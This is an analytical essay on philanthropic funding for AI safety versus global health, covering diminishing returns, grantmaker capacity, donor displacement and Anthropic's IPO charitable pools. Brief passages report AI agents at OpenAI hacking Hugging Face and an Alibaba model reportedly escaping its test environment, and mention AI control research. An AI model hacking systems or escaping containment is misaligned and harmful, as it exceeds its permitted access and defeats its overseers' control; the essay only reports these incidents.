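Around 2019 some people argued that the bottleneck was vetting instead, because donors had money and applicants had projects, but donors trusted too few evaluators to tell good projects from bad ones. By 2023 money was scarce for small projects. The FTX Future Fund, a large new funder, had collapsed in November 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median grant was about $23,000, reported that it was short of money.

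Discussion then returned to the shortage of talent. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, but Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, admitted that it had moved too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior staff and was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. By 2026 Coefficient's staff were describing a shortage of grantmakers and founders.

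These explanations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different funders and kinds of work. Whether an organisation runs out of candidates or money first also depends on its hiring standards. One that hires only people who have already led research will run out of candidates long before money, while one that would take any competent graduate will run out of money first.

### Three times the staff and three times the grants

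The clearest test so far comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (November 2025) reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year, while its annual grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Coefficient Giving's final figures were $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, and the 2025 money went to more than 200 grants.

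Mendel adds that the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same", meaning that it had roughly tripled its spending on excellent grants as well as on borderline ones.

If the returns curve had stayed fixed and only spending had changed, the last dollar of 2025 would have been worth much less than the last dollar of 2024. The table shows its value as a share of the 2024 figure. The second column ignores other donors. The third assumes, for illustration, that they gave another $46 million in each year.

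| Curvature | Coefficient's grants only | With $46 million a year from others |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 | 63% | 74% |
| η = 1 | 29% | 45% |
| η = 2 | 9% | 21% |

If η was 1 and the last dollar spent did as much good in 2025 as in 2024, then at any given level of spending, the next dollar would have done 2.2 to 3.4 times as much good in 2025 as a year earlier.

New staff could explain part of such a shift. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that extra grantmakers take charge of new areas as well as improving decisions about borderline grants. Mendel knew more than the rest of the team about theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and the colleague thought the team would have made fewer and worse grants in both areas without Mendel.

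Suppose a team divides total spending X equally among n areas with identical returns curves. The value of the next dollar is then

v = k·(X/n)^(−η)

Tripling both X and n leaves v unchanged, whatever the value of η. This holds only while the team can find new areas as good as the old ones. Mendel's colleague believes there are more such areas but doesn't list any.

Progress in AI probably shifted the curve too. By early 2025, Coefficient thought that more capable models had made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment, and that the main obstacle was now a lack of money and people rather than a lack of useful research approaches. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker who had moved from technical grants to training and recruitment, also rates technical opportunities as significantly better than in 2021. To the extent this is right, impact per dollar would have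 held up better than the table implies even without new staff, and hiring deserves less of the credit.

### How far to trust the team's judgement

The claim that impact per dollar held steady comes from the people who chose the grants, in a post meant to attract job applicants. It is also mostly a forecast. Researchers who received money in 2025 had little time to produce results by November, so the team must have been comparing how promising the grants looked when it made them. Berger had written in March that the results of the expansion remained to be seen.

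2024 is a modest standard for comparison, because Berger was disappointed with the earlier technical grants. A team can triple its spending and keep its impact per dollar constant even if its impact per dollar is low.

Grantmakers who all overlook the same problem will also overlook it when they evaluate their own work. One commenter on Mendel's post, who had criticised Coefficient and then spoken to its staff three times, thought that most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest parts of making advanced AI safe. If so, they could rate a grant as highly as last year's even though it misses the main problem. This is also an opinion, but it comes from someone outside the team.

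Even if the judgement is right, it covers a year in which the team grew almost as fast as its budget. In 2026 Coefficient has also increased spending by making larger grants and doing shorter investigations. This approach is closer to the short-run curve, where value should fall faster.

Coefficient has found it hard to predict how much it can spend. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building were on track to almost triple. GiveWell has also spent more than Coefficient expected. These misses suggest that a funder can greatly underestimate absorptive capacity, but they aren't evidence of how good the extra grants were.

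### Few good projects were ready and waiting

Peter Favaloro, who set up Open Philanthropy's new technical team, found little sign that the funder could expand simply by accepting excellent projects it had been turning away. A few months before the team's open call for proposals in early 2025, he agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back Open Philanthropy's technical work. But when staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

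Yet a year later the team had made more than 200 grants. Many of the projects probably did not exist in a fundable form until the team described the research it wanted and helped applicants improve their plans. Mendel spends most of the job trying to get better proposals, and only a minority choosing among them. Lower standards are another possible explanation for the number of grants, though Mendel's account suggests otherwise.

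Coefficient Giving describes many of its best grants as "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they were far above its funding bar. But it had to create these opportunities through active grantmaking, so they were not obvious first choices for any funder. A ranked list of opportunities is therefore a misleading picture. A donor who looks only for existing projects may reasonably conclude that the field has little room for more funding, while one with experienced staff finds a good deal more.

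### A more pessimistic estimate

Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for philanthropy aimed at the long-term future, expects the value of extra money to fall much faster. In 2026, when AI safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year, Stein-Perlman guessed that the remaining funding opportunities were several times worse than the average because donors had already funded the best ones. Doubling the field's spending would roughly halve their value again, which corresponds to an η of about 1, or logarithmic returns.

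Stein-Perlman gives two reasons for the decline. The people and organisations funded later tend to be less good. And even if everyone were equally skilled, the first 100 people in a field would work on more important problems than the 100 who join when it already has 900.

The two guesses are consistent with each other. Suppose every dollar was equally valuable until annual spending reached some level x₀, and that returns were logarithmic after that. At spending x, the average dollar is worth

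1 + ln(x/x₀)

times as much as the next one. With x at $1 billion, the ratio is four if x₀ is about $50 million, and five if x₀ is about $18 million. Donors were spending roughly that much on AI safety in the late 2010s, which is a plausible time for the easiest opportunities to have started running out. Of course, two guesses can agree and both be wrong.

In a separate comment, Stein-Perlman valued a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits at about 50 billion marginal dollars. If the field spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year, the average dollar is worth 25 to 50 times as much as the next one, far more than "several times". Logarithmic returns could not produce so large a gap in a field of this size. Much of the field's value may come from people who would be very hard to replace at any price, in which case dividing its total value by its spending overstates how much of that value is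 due to money.

By the same estimate, a researcher who contributes 1/5,000 of the field's value is worth $10 million a year in donations. New people tend to add much less than the average person already in the field, so this doesn't mean a donor should pay $10 million to recruit one.

Stein-Perlman still considers the remaining opportunities very good and thinks donors should spend faster. The estimate conflicts less with Mendel's account than it seems to, because Mendel compared two years with different numbers of staff and different AI systems, while Stein-Perlman estimated the effect of adding money to current spending. Neither figure is a measurement. But a donor who wants the field to use a large gift within a year should probably expect returns to diminish at least as steeply as Stein-Perlman estimates, because most of what kept Coefficient's returns from diminishing faster in 2025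 took time to build.

### Why outside donors may find better grants

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend AI safety grants to other donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons.

Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising work, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Policy groups also often need varied funders to be credible. A European group benefits from European donors, for example, and many grantees don't want Good Ventures to supply most of their budget. Independent donors can also correct Coefficient's mistakes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for technical research when Coefficient was too slow to expand. The whole field is small compared with the risk. Donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion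 to limit climate change in 2023, around 20 times what Coefficient estimates donors gave to AI safety in 2024.

The fourth reason can't explain the multiple of 2 to 5, even if it is true, because a shortage of money across the whole field would make Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too. The explanation must be restrictions on where each donor's money can go.

To illustrate these restrictions with invented numbers, suppose a field has two halves with equally good opportunities and logarithmic returns. A large foundation gives $90 million to one half and can't fund the other, which gets $30 million from everyone else. The next dollar then does three times as much good in the second half. The field looks nearly full to the foundation, but other donors can still find excellent grants. This advantage can disappear quickly. An extra $15 million for the second half would reduce the ratio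 to two, and an extra $60 million in total would remove the advantage.

Limits on a single donor's share can have a similar effect. Suppose a group will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, so each outside dollar lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. If money given to this group is v times as valuable as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the outside dollar is worth 2v − 1 times as much as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, because the matching dollar would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant. That is twice as much when v is 1.5 and five times as much when v is 3. When v is 1, the match adds no value, even though the group receives twice as much money.

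These limits matter because one funder dominates AI safety. Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to the field as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*.

*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (Todd, 2025) provides some independent support for the claim. Todd estimated that a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round had a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as Good Ventures'. He also listed organisations that could together use another $10 million, and called the list a rough lower bound on what a donor could achieve. It included MATS, although adding more fellows probably had diminishing returns, and Non-trivial, a high-school programme with a $1 million funding gap. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. That had not fully happened by May 2026,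 when Muehlhauser still described other funders' money as scarcer than Coefficient's.

Coefficient has not published the calculation behind its range, and it made the claim while inviting donors who could give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The direction of the claimed effect is more believable than its size. The claim is also about grants that Good Ventures can't or won't make, so a new donor who gives to the same groups in the same way should expect roughly Good Ventures' marginal returns.

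### Results without a common unit

AI safety grants have produced work that governments and AI developers use. Coefficient funded Cybench, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers and government institutes now use it before a model's public release. Governments have cited data from Epoch AI. Redwood Research developed methods for keeping AI systems under control even if they try to get around their safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute now does similar work. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS.

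These examples are better evidence than a count of papers, but a funder picked these successes from a decade of grants. An estimate of the average return would also have to include the failures and any grants that did harm. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The marginal return is even harder to estimate, because what the first $250,000 did for MATS is weak evidence of what another $250,000 would do there now.

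Theorem, the software verification company that grew out of one of Mendel's grants, later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group at Y Combinator, a programme for new companies. Its founders say they would probably have aimed much lower without the grant. But investors were judging whether Theorem could make money, so the high valuation doesn't show that AI has become safer.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to score even an important result. AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood helped investigate, and OpenAI published a good deal about the incident. Stein-Perlman posted a note from a friend, who called this a great win for groups that work with AI companies. The friend contrasted it with Alibaba's response when one of its models reportedly escaped its test environment.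 Alibaba disclosed only a few sentences in a long research paper and later contradicted them.

Another commenter was much less impressed. The investigators could examine only 7 to 13 July and answer only seven set questions, and they had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. To calculate the return on grants from this investigation, a donor would have to estimate how much the disclosure reduced the risk of a catastrophe and divide the credit between the nonprofits and OpenAI's staff. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and nobody can say how many such investigations would justify that sum.

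According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI planned to use its new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, train at least 20 fellows annually and start a team on technical policy questions. It will be easy to check whether FAR.AI hires these people, but harder to find out how many of them would have done similar work elsewhere. The group also aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, but it set that goal itself and did not define a breakthrough.

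AI safety has no unit equivalent to a death prevented, which counts the same in Chad as in Nigeria, though health programmes have measurement problems too. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes an attempt to find exchange rates between outputs such as a new policy researcher and a new think tank. One commenter would value the survey's policy researcher at less than half the median answer, and someone with real experience of government at more than ten times that researcher. Another could not see why an AI think tank at the United Nations had scored so much lower than one in the United States.

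Experienced grantmakers face the same difficulty. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes a grantmaker's first-hand account of changing teams, based on a sense that training and recruitment did several times, perhaps ten times, as much good as technical grants. If comparisons between two teams at the same funder are that uncertain, outsiders can't expect to detect a 20% or even a 50% fall in the value of the last dollar.

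Stein-Perlman argues that judging a past grant is often no easier than judging an application, because a funder has to investigate what the work achieved and whether it would have happened without the grant.

Coefficient's staff record predictions of the main outcomes of the grants they approve and later check what happened, partly because there are few other signs of progress on catastrophic risks. Comparing the predictions with the results for 2024 and 2025 would show whether grantees delivered what the team expected as its spending tripled. This would be a fairer test than the team's general impression, although a grantee can meet every target without affecting how safely companies build AI.

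## Comparing the next dollar in health and in AI safety

Health and AI safety have no common unit of benefit, so a donor choosing between them has to use their own judgement to set M, the value of the next AI safety dollar divided by the value of the next health dollar at present levels of spending. The donor can then use the returns curves to work out how much money each field should get.

### How far AI safety can grow before health overtakes it

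Set the value of the next health dollar at 1, and suppose it stays there however much donors give. The next AI safety dollar is then worth M, and its value falls to M·s^(−η) when spending on AI safety grows by a factor of s. The two are equal when

s = M^(1/η)

The table shows how many times its present size AI safety spending should reach before a donor switches to health.

| Value of M | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
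|---|---|---|---|
| M = 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| M = 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| M = 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

The main AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If M is 10, the field should grow to about $5.9 billion a year when η is 2, and to $18.5 billion when η is 1. An η of 0.5 implies $185 billion, which is so far from present spending that the formula is unreliable there. Halving η squares the growth factor, so a mistake about η changes the result most for donors who think M is high.

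The right η also depends on how soon the money must be spent. A donor with M = 10 might want to stop giving once spending reaches three times its present level on the short-run curve, or ten times on the long-run curve.

Suppose two donors both put M at 3, but one thinks η is 2 and the other thinks it is 0.5. Both should give their next dollar to AI safety, but the first should stop when spending on the field reaches 1.7 times its present level, and the second when it reaches nine times. Two other donors agree that η is 1, but one puts M at 0.5 and the other at 20. The first should give nothing to AI safety, while the second should keep giving until the field is 20 times as large. All four can agree that health has more room for funding, since that affects how much a field should get before a dollar does more good in the other, not which field makes better use of a dollar now.

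### When M is below 1, or health's value falls too

If M is below 1, so is the growth factor. A donor who puts M at 0.5 and η at 1 thinks AI safety should have half its current funding. Most donors cannot take back what others have given, so they would give to health, but Coefficient Giving, as the dominant funder, could shrink the field.

Health's value also falls as spending grows, which leaves more room for AI safety. If health spending grows by a factor of h and its curvature is η_H, the break-even point becomes

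s = (M·h^(η_H))^(1/η)

For example, suppose donors add a total of $10 billion a year to GiveWell's $1 billion and AI safety's $1.85 billion, with M = 3, η = 1 for AI safety and η = 0.375 for health. If the value of an extra health dollar stayed flat as funding grew, AI safety should get $3.7 billion of the new money and health $6.3 billion. If it falls as η = 0.375 implies, AI safety should get about $7.2 billion and health $2.8 billion, and the last dollar in either field would do about 61% as much good as a health dollar does today. The split changes this much because $6.3 billion would be a very large increase on GiveWell's $1 billion. It would change less if GiveWell found as many new programmes as it hopes to.

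Cash transfers limit this effect. They set a floor of about 3.3x, and GiveWell's bar is 6x, so the value of the next dollar in health should not fall below about 55% of its present level while cash transfers can absorb more money. That fall would multiply M by at most 1.8. A donor who puts M at 0.5 would therefore still prefer cash transfers to AI safety after all the better health programmes had run out of room. A donor who puts M at 0.7 should fund health until GiveWell's spending has grown about 2.6-fold, and then start funding AI safety.

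### What M depends on

M depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much the next dollar lowers that chance, whether the lives of future generations count, and how much a donor trusts estimates that nobody can test.

GiveWell's 2024 bed net grant saves a life for about $4,300 at 14x, so a programme at GiveWell's 6x bar should save one for about $10,000. The next $1 billion for health would then save about 100,000 lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so $1 billion for AI safety would save as many on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 80,000. M would then be roughly 1, counting only people alive today and treating every death alike. If the reduction were 1 in 8,000, M would be 10, but no study could detect a reduction of either size.

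### The case for health first

Health donors can find out whether their money worked, and GiveWell can drop a programme that disappoints. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks offer much less feedback, because they aim to prevent a catastrophe and it is hard to learn from one not happening. Open Philanthropy warns in *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* that some key premises behind such grants may not become clear for decades.

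Weak evidence is also a reason to lower a high estimate of M. Suppose a donor thinks M is about 1, then reads an analysis that puts it at 10. If the donor gives both estimates equal weight, the new estimate is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2. If the analysis gets only a fifth of the total weight, the new estimate is 1.6, and with η = 1 AI safety funding should grow by 60% instead of tenfold. Coefficient Giving quotes a similar argument from GiveWell, that estimates for speculative work are a poor guide for comparing approaches because they depend heavily on assumptions that are very hard to pin down.

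Health programmes also have the advantage of scale, because a donor can give them another $100 million with little risk of wasting the last dollar. But they would not stay as cost-effective at every scale. *MacKenzie Scott's $26 billion in QALYs* considers the effect of directing her giving to the most cost-effective health work instead. At current prices, the money would prevent about 4.2 million child deaths, most of the worldwide deaths of children under five in a year. The post acknowledges that no amount of money could prevent that many deaths at the current cost of preventing one with bed nets.

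### The case for AI safety first

If M is large enough, AI safety remains the better choice despite a shortage of people. With M at 100 and η at 2, AI safety spending would still have to grow tenfold before the next dollar did as much good in health. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* applies this reasoning to other causes. It uses estimates that campaigns for cage-free hens do about a thousand times as much good per dollar as criminal justice reform. Returns to the campaigns would diminish as spending grew, but they would have to fall a thousandfold to remove the advantage.

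Economists have argued that society spends far too little on AI risk even if future generations count for nothing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies will spend to save an American life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones then multiplies three numbers to estimate how much a country should spend:

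- A 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, which is an elasticity of 0.01.
- The risk itself is 1%.
- The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption.

The product is 1.8% of GDP. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, the best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP, or about $290 billion a year for the United States. That is more than 150 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. In most of the exceptions, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

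*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger figure. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the very low risk estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this figure is for removing the risk completely, and it does not measure how much risk an actual grant would remove.

Neither result shows that M is above 1, because both compare AI safety with ordinary consumption in a rich society. Bed nets are a much more demanding comparison. US agencies accept a cost of $10 million per life saved, so if health programmes can save a life for $10,000, a dollar spent on them saves a thousand times as many lives. A dollar spent on AI safety could therefore do a hundred times as much good as ordinary American consumption and still do only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on health.

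Jones's baseline case assumes that half of a 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the avoidable part. For the United States, that means spending about $29 trillion to reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Counting everyone in the world, the cost is about $1.4 million per life, or 140 times GiveWell's cost per life. However, Jones chose this relationship between spending and risk to study spending on the scale of a national economy, and the next $1 billion could reduce risk by far more per dollar than it implies.

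Using the elasticity gives a more favourable estimate. If donors kept giving $1.85 billion a year for a decade, adding 1% would cost $185 million. At an elasticity of 0.01, this would lower a 1% risk by one in a million, saving about 8,200 people on average at $22,500 each, so M would be about 0.4. M would be about 4 if the risk were 10%, and about 44 if the elasticity were also 0.1. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but calls the elasticity only plausible.

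The strongest argument for AI safety may therefore be that M has a reasonable chance of being very large. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, used this kind of reasoning when he ran Open Philanthropy. He listed four ways in which the foundation might later find something much better than GiveWell's top charities:

- It might come to value the far future more highly.
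- It might come to value animals more highly.
- A cause such as AI risk or pandemics might turn out to have room for billions of dollars.
- It might find something that nobody had thought of.

If each has an independent 10% chance of offering opportunities five times as good as GiveWell's charities, there is a 34% chance that at least one does. Even if the opportunities were worthless otherwise, they would be worth 1.7 times as much as GiveWell's charities on average. A donor can therefore think M is probably below 1 and still expect AI safety to do more good on average.

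Readers of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also disagreed about whether GiveWell would recommend only AI safety organisations if it wanted to save as many people as possible. Commenters answered that GiveWell looks for charities with very sound data behind them, and a search limited in that way cannot settle which charities would save the most people.

### The case for splitting the money

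A donor may also refuse to choose a value for M. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* defines a worldview as a set of moral and practical assumptions about how to do good. Someone who cares most about measurable gains for the poorest people holds a different worldview from someone who wants to protect the long-term future. Coefficient Giving doubts that any neutral scale can rank these worldviews. It divides its money according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this split will not maximise impact by any single standard.

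Diminishing returns give a more practical reason to split. According to Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, giving ten times as much to one cause might do only twice as much good, so at some point it is better to move to another. In the isoelastic formula, that example implies an η of about 0.7, and the last dollar given after the increase does a fifth as much good as the last dollar given before it. Switching at that point makes sense only if a dollar to the first cause originally did less than five times as much good as a dollar to the alternative. A donor therefore needs at least a rough idea of M to justify a split by diminishing returns.

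Splitting money between conventional and unconventional work can also protect a donor against a basic mistake. Karnofsky was comfortable making large bets on unconventional work, but would have been uncomfortable if Open Philanthropy had funded nothing else. Splitting the money seemed more sensible to him than trying to handle this worry by guessing the probability that he was badly misguided.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that fixed budgets imply inconsistent values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this year a foundation's last $10 million for health saves 1,000 lives, and its last $10 million for AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Next year the last $10 million for health still saves 1,000 lives, but other AI safety donors have left, so the last $10 million for AI safety lowers the risk by three in a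 million. If the foundation moved $10 million from AI safety to health this year and did the reverse next year, it would save the same number of lives and reduce the risk by an extra two in a million for the same money. People who hold either worldview should welcome the trade, so a foundation that keeps its budgets fixed is wasting money by its own standards.

This is a good argument against rigid budgets, but it does not supply the missing value of M. It also requires the foundation to predict next year's opportunities. Sempere criticizes a simple version of the scheme and thinks Open Philanthropy's version was probably more sophisticated.

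### How Coefficient divides its money

Within its health and wellbeing work, Coefficient follows the rule of equal marginal returns that Oehlsen describes, but it does not use that rule to divide money between health and AI. It judges health grants by the years of healthy life and income they add, and AI grants by how much they lower the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people.

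Open Philanthropy still considers changes in relative value. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, describes how it began reviewing the split between the two portfolios in late 2022. The fall in its assets justified larger cuts to health, where more grants are close to the funding bar. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund strengthened the case for work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars to this work, so its forecast of future funding fell by more than half. Assuming logarithmic returns, it concluded that the next dollar spent on catastrophic risks would do more than twice as much good as it had previously estimated. Rapid progress in AI also led Berger personally to think that avoiding bad outcomes was more important.

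Open Philanthropy therefore cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, without deciding how many lives a given reduction in risk was worth. This can be reasonable because, in the break-even formula with η = 1, doubling M doubles the growth factor, whatever M was before. A funder whose split was about right can therefore adjust to news without knowing M, but these adjustments won't correct a split that was wrong to begin with.

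Open Philanthropy also said it would double the spending only if it found enough good grants. It had raised its bar for catastrophic risks after FTX's collapse and decided to keep it there. The supply of projects above that bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though early evidence suggested growth was slowing. If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move money elsewhere, and it had not decided which. Berger expected to revisit the split before the end of 2026.

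Coefficient's leaders disagree about how much weight to give diversification. When Alexander Berger and Otis Reid explained their support for GiveWell in December 2025, Berger saw extra value in funding its safer, better-evidenced grants alongside Coefficient's riskier ones, even if they were slightly less cost-effective. Reid thought the comparison of returns already captured these benefits. Coefficient Giving reported the same disagreement in July 2026, when Berger called the extra value modest. They were discussing two kinds of health and wellbeing grants, which can at least be compared on one scale. To choose between health and AI, Reid's approach would need a value for M, while Berger's could justify some spending on both without one.

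### When one donor's gift displaces another's

A gift does less for its recipient if it leads another donor to give less. This effect, called displacement, matters here because one foundation funds both fields.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can spend her money elsewhere, and vice versa, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other.

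GiveWell faced a real case that year when a donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had not told GiveWell and had given after the target was met, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million added $500,000.

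The problem was larger in 2015, when Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considered three ways to share the cost with individual donors:

- Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given and then fill whatever gaps remained. The charities would get all the money they needed, but individuals' gifts would only save Good Ventures money. GiveWell called this "funging".
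- Good Ventures could match each dollar from individuals. This would encourage them to give, but their choices would then decide how much Good Ventures gave and to whom.
- Good Ventures could commit to a fixed share in advance, whatever anyone else did.

GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, a fixed 50% share of a wide set of funding gaps worth about $89 million. This was more than the $24.9 million needed to fill the most important gaps, which GiveWell wanted Good Ventures to cover in full. GiveWell worried that if Good Ventures paid for everything, the charities would lose tens of millions of dollars from individuals in the short run and more later. It admitted that 50% was partly a convenient number, chosen so that the share would not seem to depend on what individuals were likely to give.

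Critics asked why a foundation as wealthy as Good Ventures would leave good charities short of money. In *GiveWell*, part of a series of blog posts, Hoffman distinguished two possible justifications. If Good Ventures had better uses for its money than the top charities, it should not have funded them at all, or should have cut its funding until those other uses were no longer better. If the charities were better than its alternatives, and it held back because other donors would otherwise spend their money badly, it should have paid as little as possible. That would have put Good Ventures in conflict with the donors who relied on GiveWell's advice.

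The argument is less decisive if a foundation cares about how much donors give over many years. If paying half this year encourages individuals to give more later, the charities may end up with more money in total. But GiveWell had no measurement of how donors respond.

A fixed share does not fully prevent displacement either. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap can carry over to the next year. Suppose Good Ventures always pays half of the gap it finds at the start of a year, and an individual gives an extra $1 million. Next year's gap is $1 million smaller, so Good Ventures gives $500,000 less. The following year it gives $250,000 less, and so on until the reductions add up to the full $1 million. If only a share c of any unfilled gap carries over, the share of the gift that is eventually displaced is

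d = c/(2 − c)

A third of the gift is displaced when half of the gap carries over, and none is displaced when the gap lasts only one year.

Displaced money still does some good, because the other donor spends it elsewhere. If the intended gift is worth v per dollar and the other donor's alternative is worth w, each dollar of the gift is worth (1 − d)·v + d·w. Suppose someone gives to a health charity, and half of the gift is displaced into AI safety. The gift is worth 0.6 times its intended value if the donor puts M at 0.2, and 5.5 times if the donor puts M at 10.

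Good Ventures dropped the 2015 approach a year later and has since set budgets that are not tied to the charities' gaps, but other donors' gifts can still displace some of its funding. Coefficient Giving renewed its support in 2025 partly because GiveWell had a shortfall in other donations. If others had given more, Coefficient might have given less and spent the difference on its other health and wellbeing work. This matters little to a donor who accepts Coefficient's estimate that the last dollar does about as much good in either place. Displacement from health into AI is less likely in any one year, since Coefficient reviews that split only occasionally.

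### Small donors and large foundations

A gift of $5,000 has no noticeable effect on the value of the next dollar in a field that receives $1.85 billion a year. A small donor can therefore ignore η and give everything to whichever field is better now. If M is 10, splitting the gift equally does 55% as much good as giving it all to AI safety. If M is 0.5, splitting does 75% as much good as giving it all to health. Coefficient Giving agrees that smaller donors, or those with strong convictions, can sensibly concentrate on one area.

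A foundation that adds $1 billion a year to AI safety raises the field's spending by 54%. With η = 1, the value of the next dollar falls by about 35%, so the foundation has to plan at what level of spending it will stop adding money. A small donor can switch fields every year without harming anyone, but a large foundation also has to consider the people who depend on its funding. In 2016, a change in Open Philanthropy's view of the relative value of GiveWell's charities could have changed its ideal support for them by more than $100 million a year. Karnofsky thought that following every such change would make planning very hard for grantees and other donors. Open Philanthropy decided to review its allocations about once a year and to make any cuts slowly.

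Access to particular grants can matter more than the average value of a field. If Coefficient is right about the grants it can offer outside donors, someone who would put M at 1 for Good Ventures' money might put it at 2 to 5 for their own. The break-even formula still applies, but s now measures growth in spending on those grants. If they total only $50 million a year and η is 1, an M of 3 justifies adding $100 million. Individual health donors rarely have this advantage, because GiveWell can usually raise money for a good programme from many sources.

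Finding good grants takes time. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes one person's attempt to evaluate marginal donations to AI safety nonprofits. The author spent about 20 hours on it, too few to cover the more than 50 nonprofits, and expected to write something quite different after 100 hours. If a donor's time is worth $50 an hour, 100 hours costs $5,000, which is half of a $10,000 gift but 0.5% of a $1 million one.

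In health, GiveWell's researchers have already done this work, and anyone can use it for free. Small donors to AI safety can give through a fund whose judgement they trust, though they may then fund the same grants as larger donors. They can do better when they already know a project well. A researcher who has worked with a promising student can pay the student's $3,000 computing bill without investigating, while a large foundation might spend more than that checking the application.

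## How wealth from AI companies changes the comparison

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its founders, many of its employees and the company itself have promised a large part of their shares to charity. If much of this money reaches global health or AI safety, an extra dollar in each field will do less good than it does today, and the drop will probably be larger in AI safety. Other donors have to decide whether to give before this money arrives.

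### Anthropic's charitable pools

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50, but the price had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The charitable pools consist of shares, so each published value depends on the share price used to calculate it. The last column of the table restates all the values at the 23 November closing price.

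| Pool | Published value | Share price used | Value at $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | $74 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | about $95 | $21 billion |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | about $95 | $49 billion |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | $83 | $118 billion |

The total is about $262 billion, roughly 90 times what GiveWell and the main AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026.

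The Public Benefit Fund is a separate company that Anthropic owns. It holds 846.8 million shares, which were 5% of the total in June. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. The first addition could come at about $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November, and would double the fund's value from that date to about $148 billion.

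Anthropic has not said when the fund will start giving. In October it had not named the people who would oversee the fund or the groups that would receive money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). It has since promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

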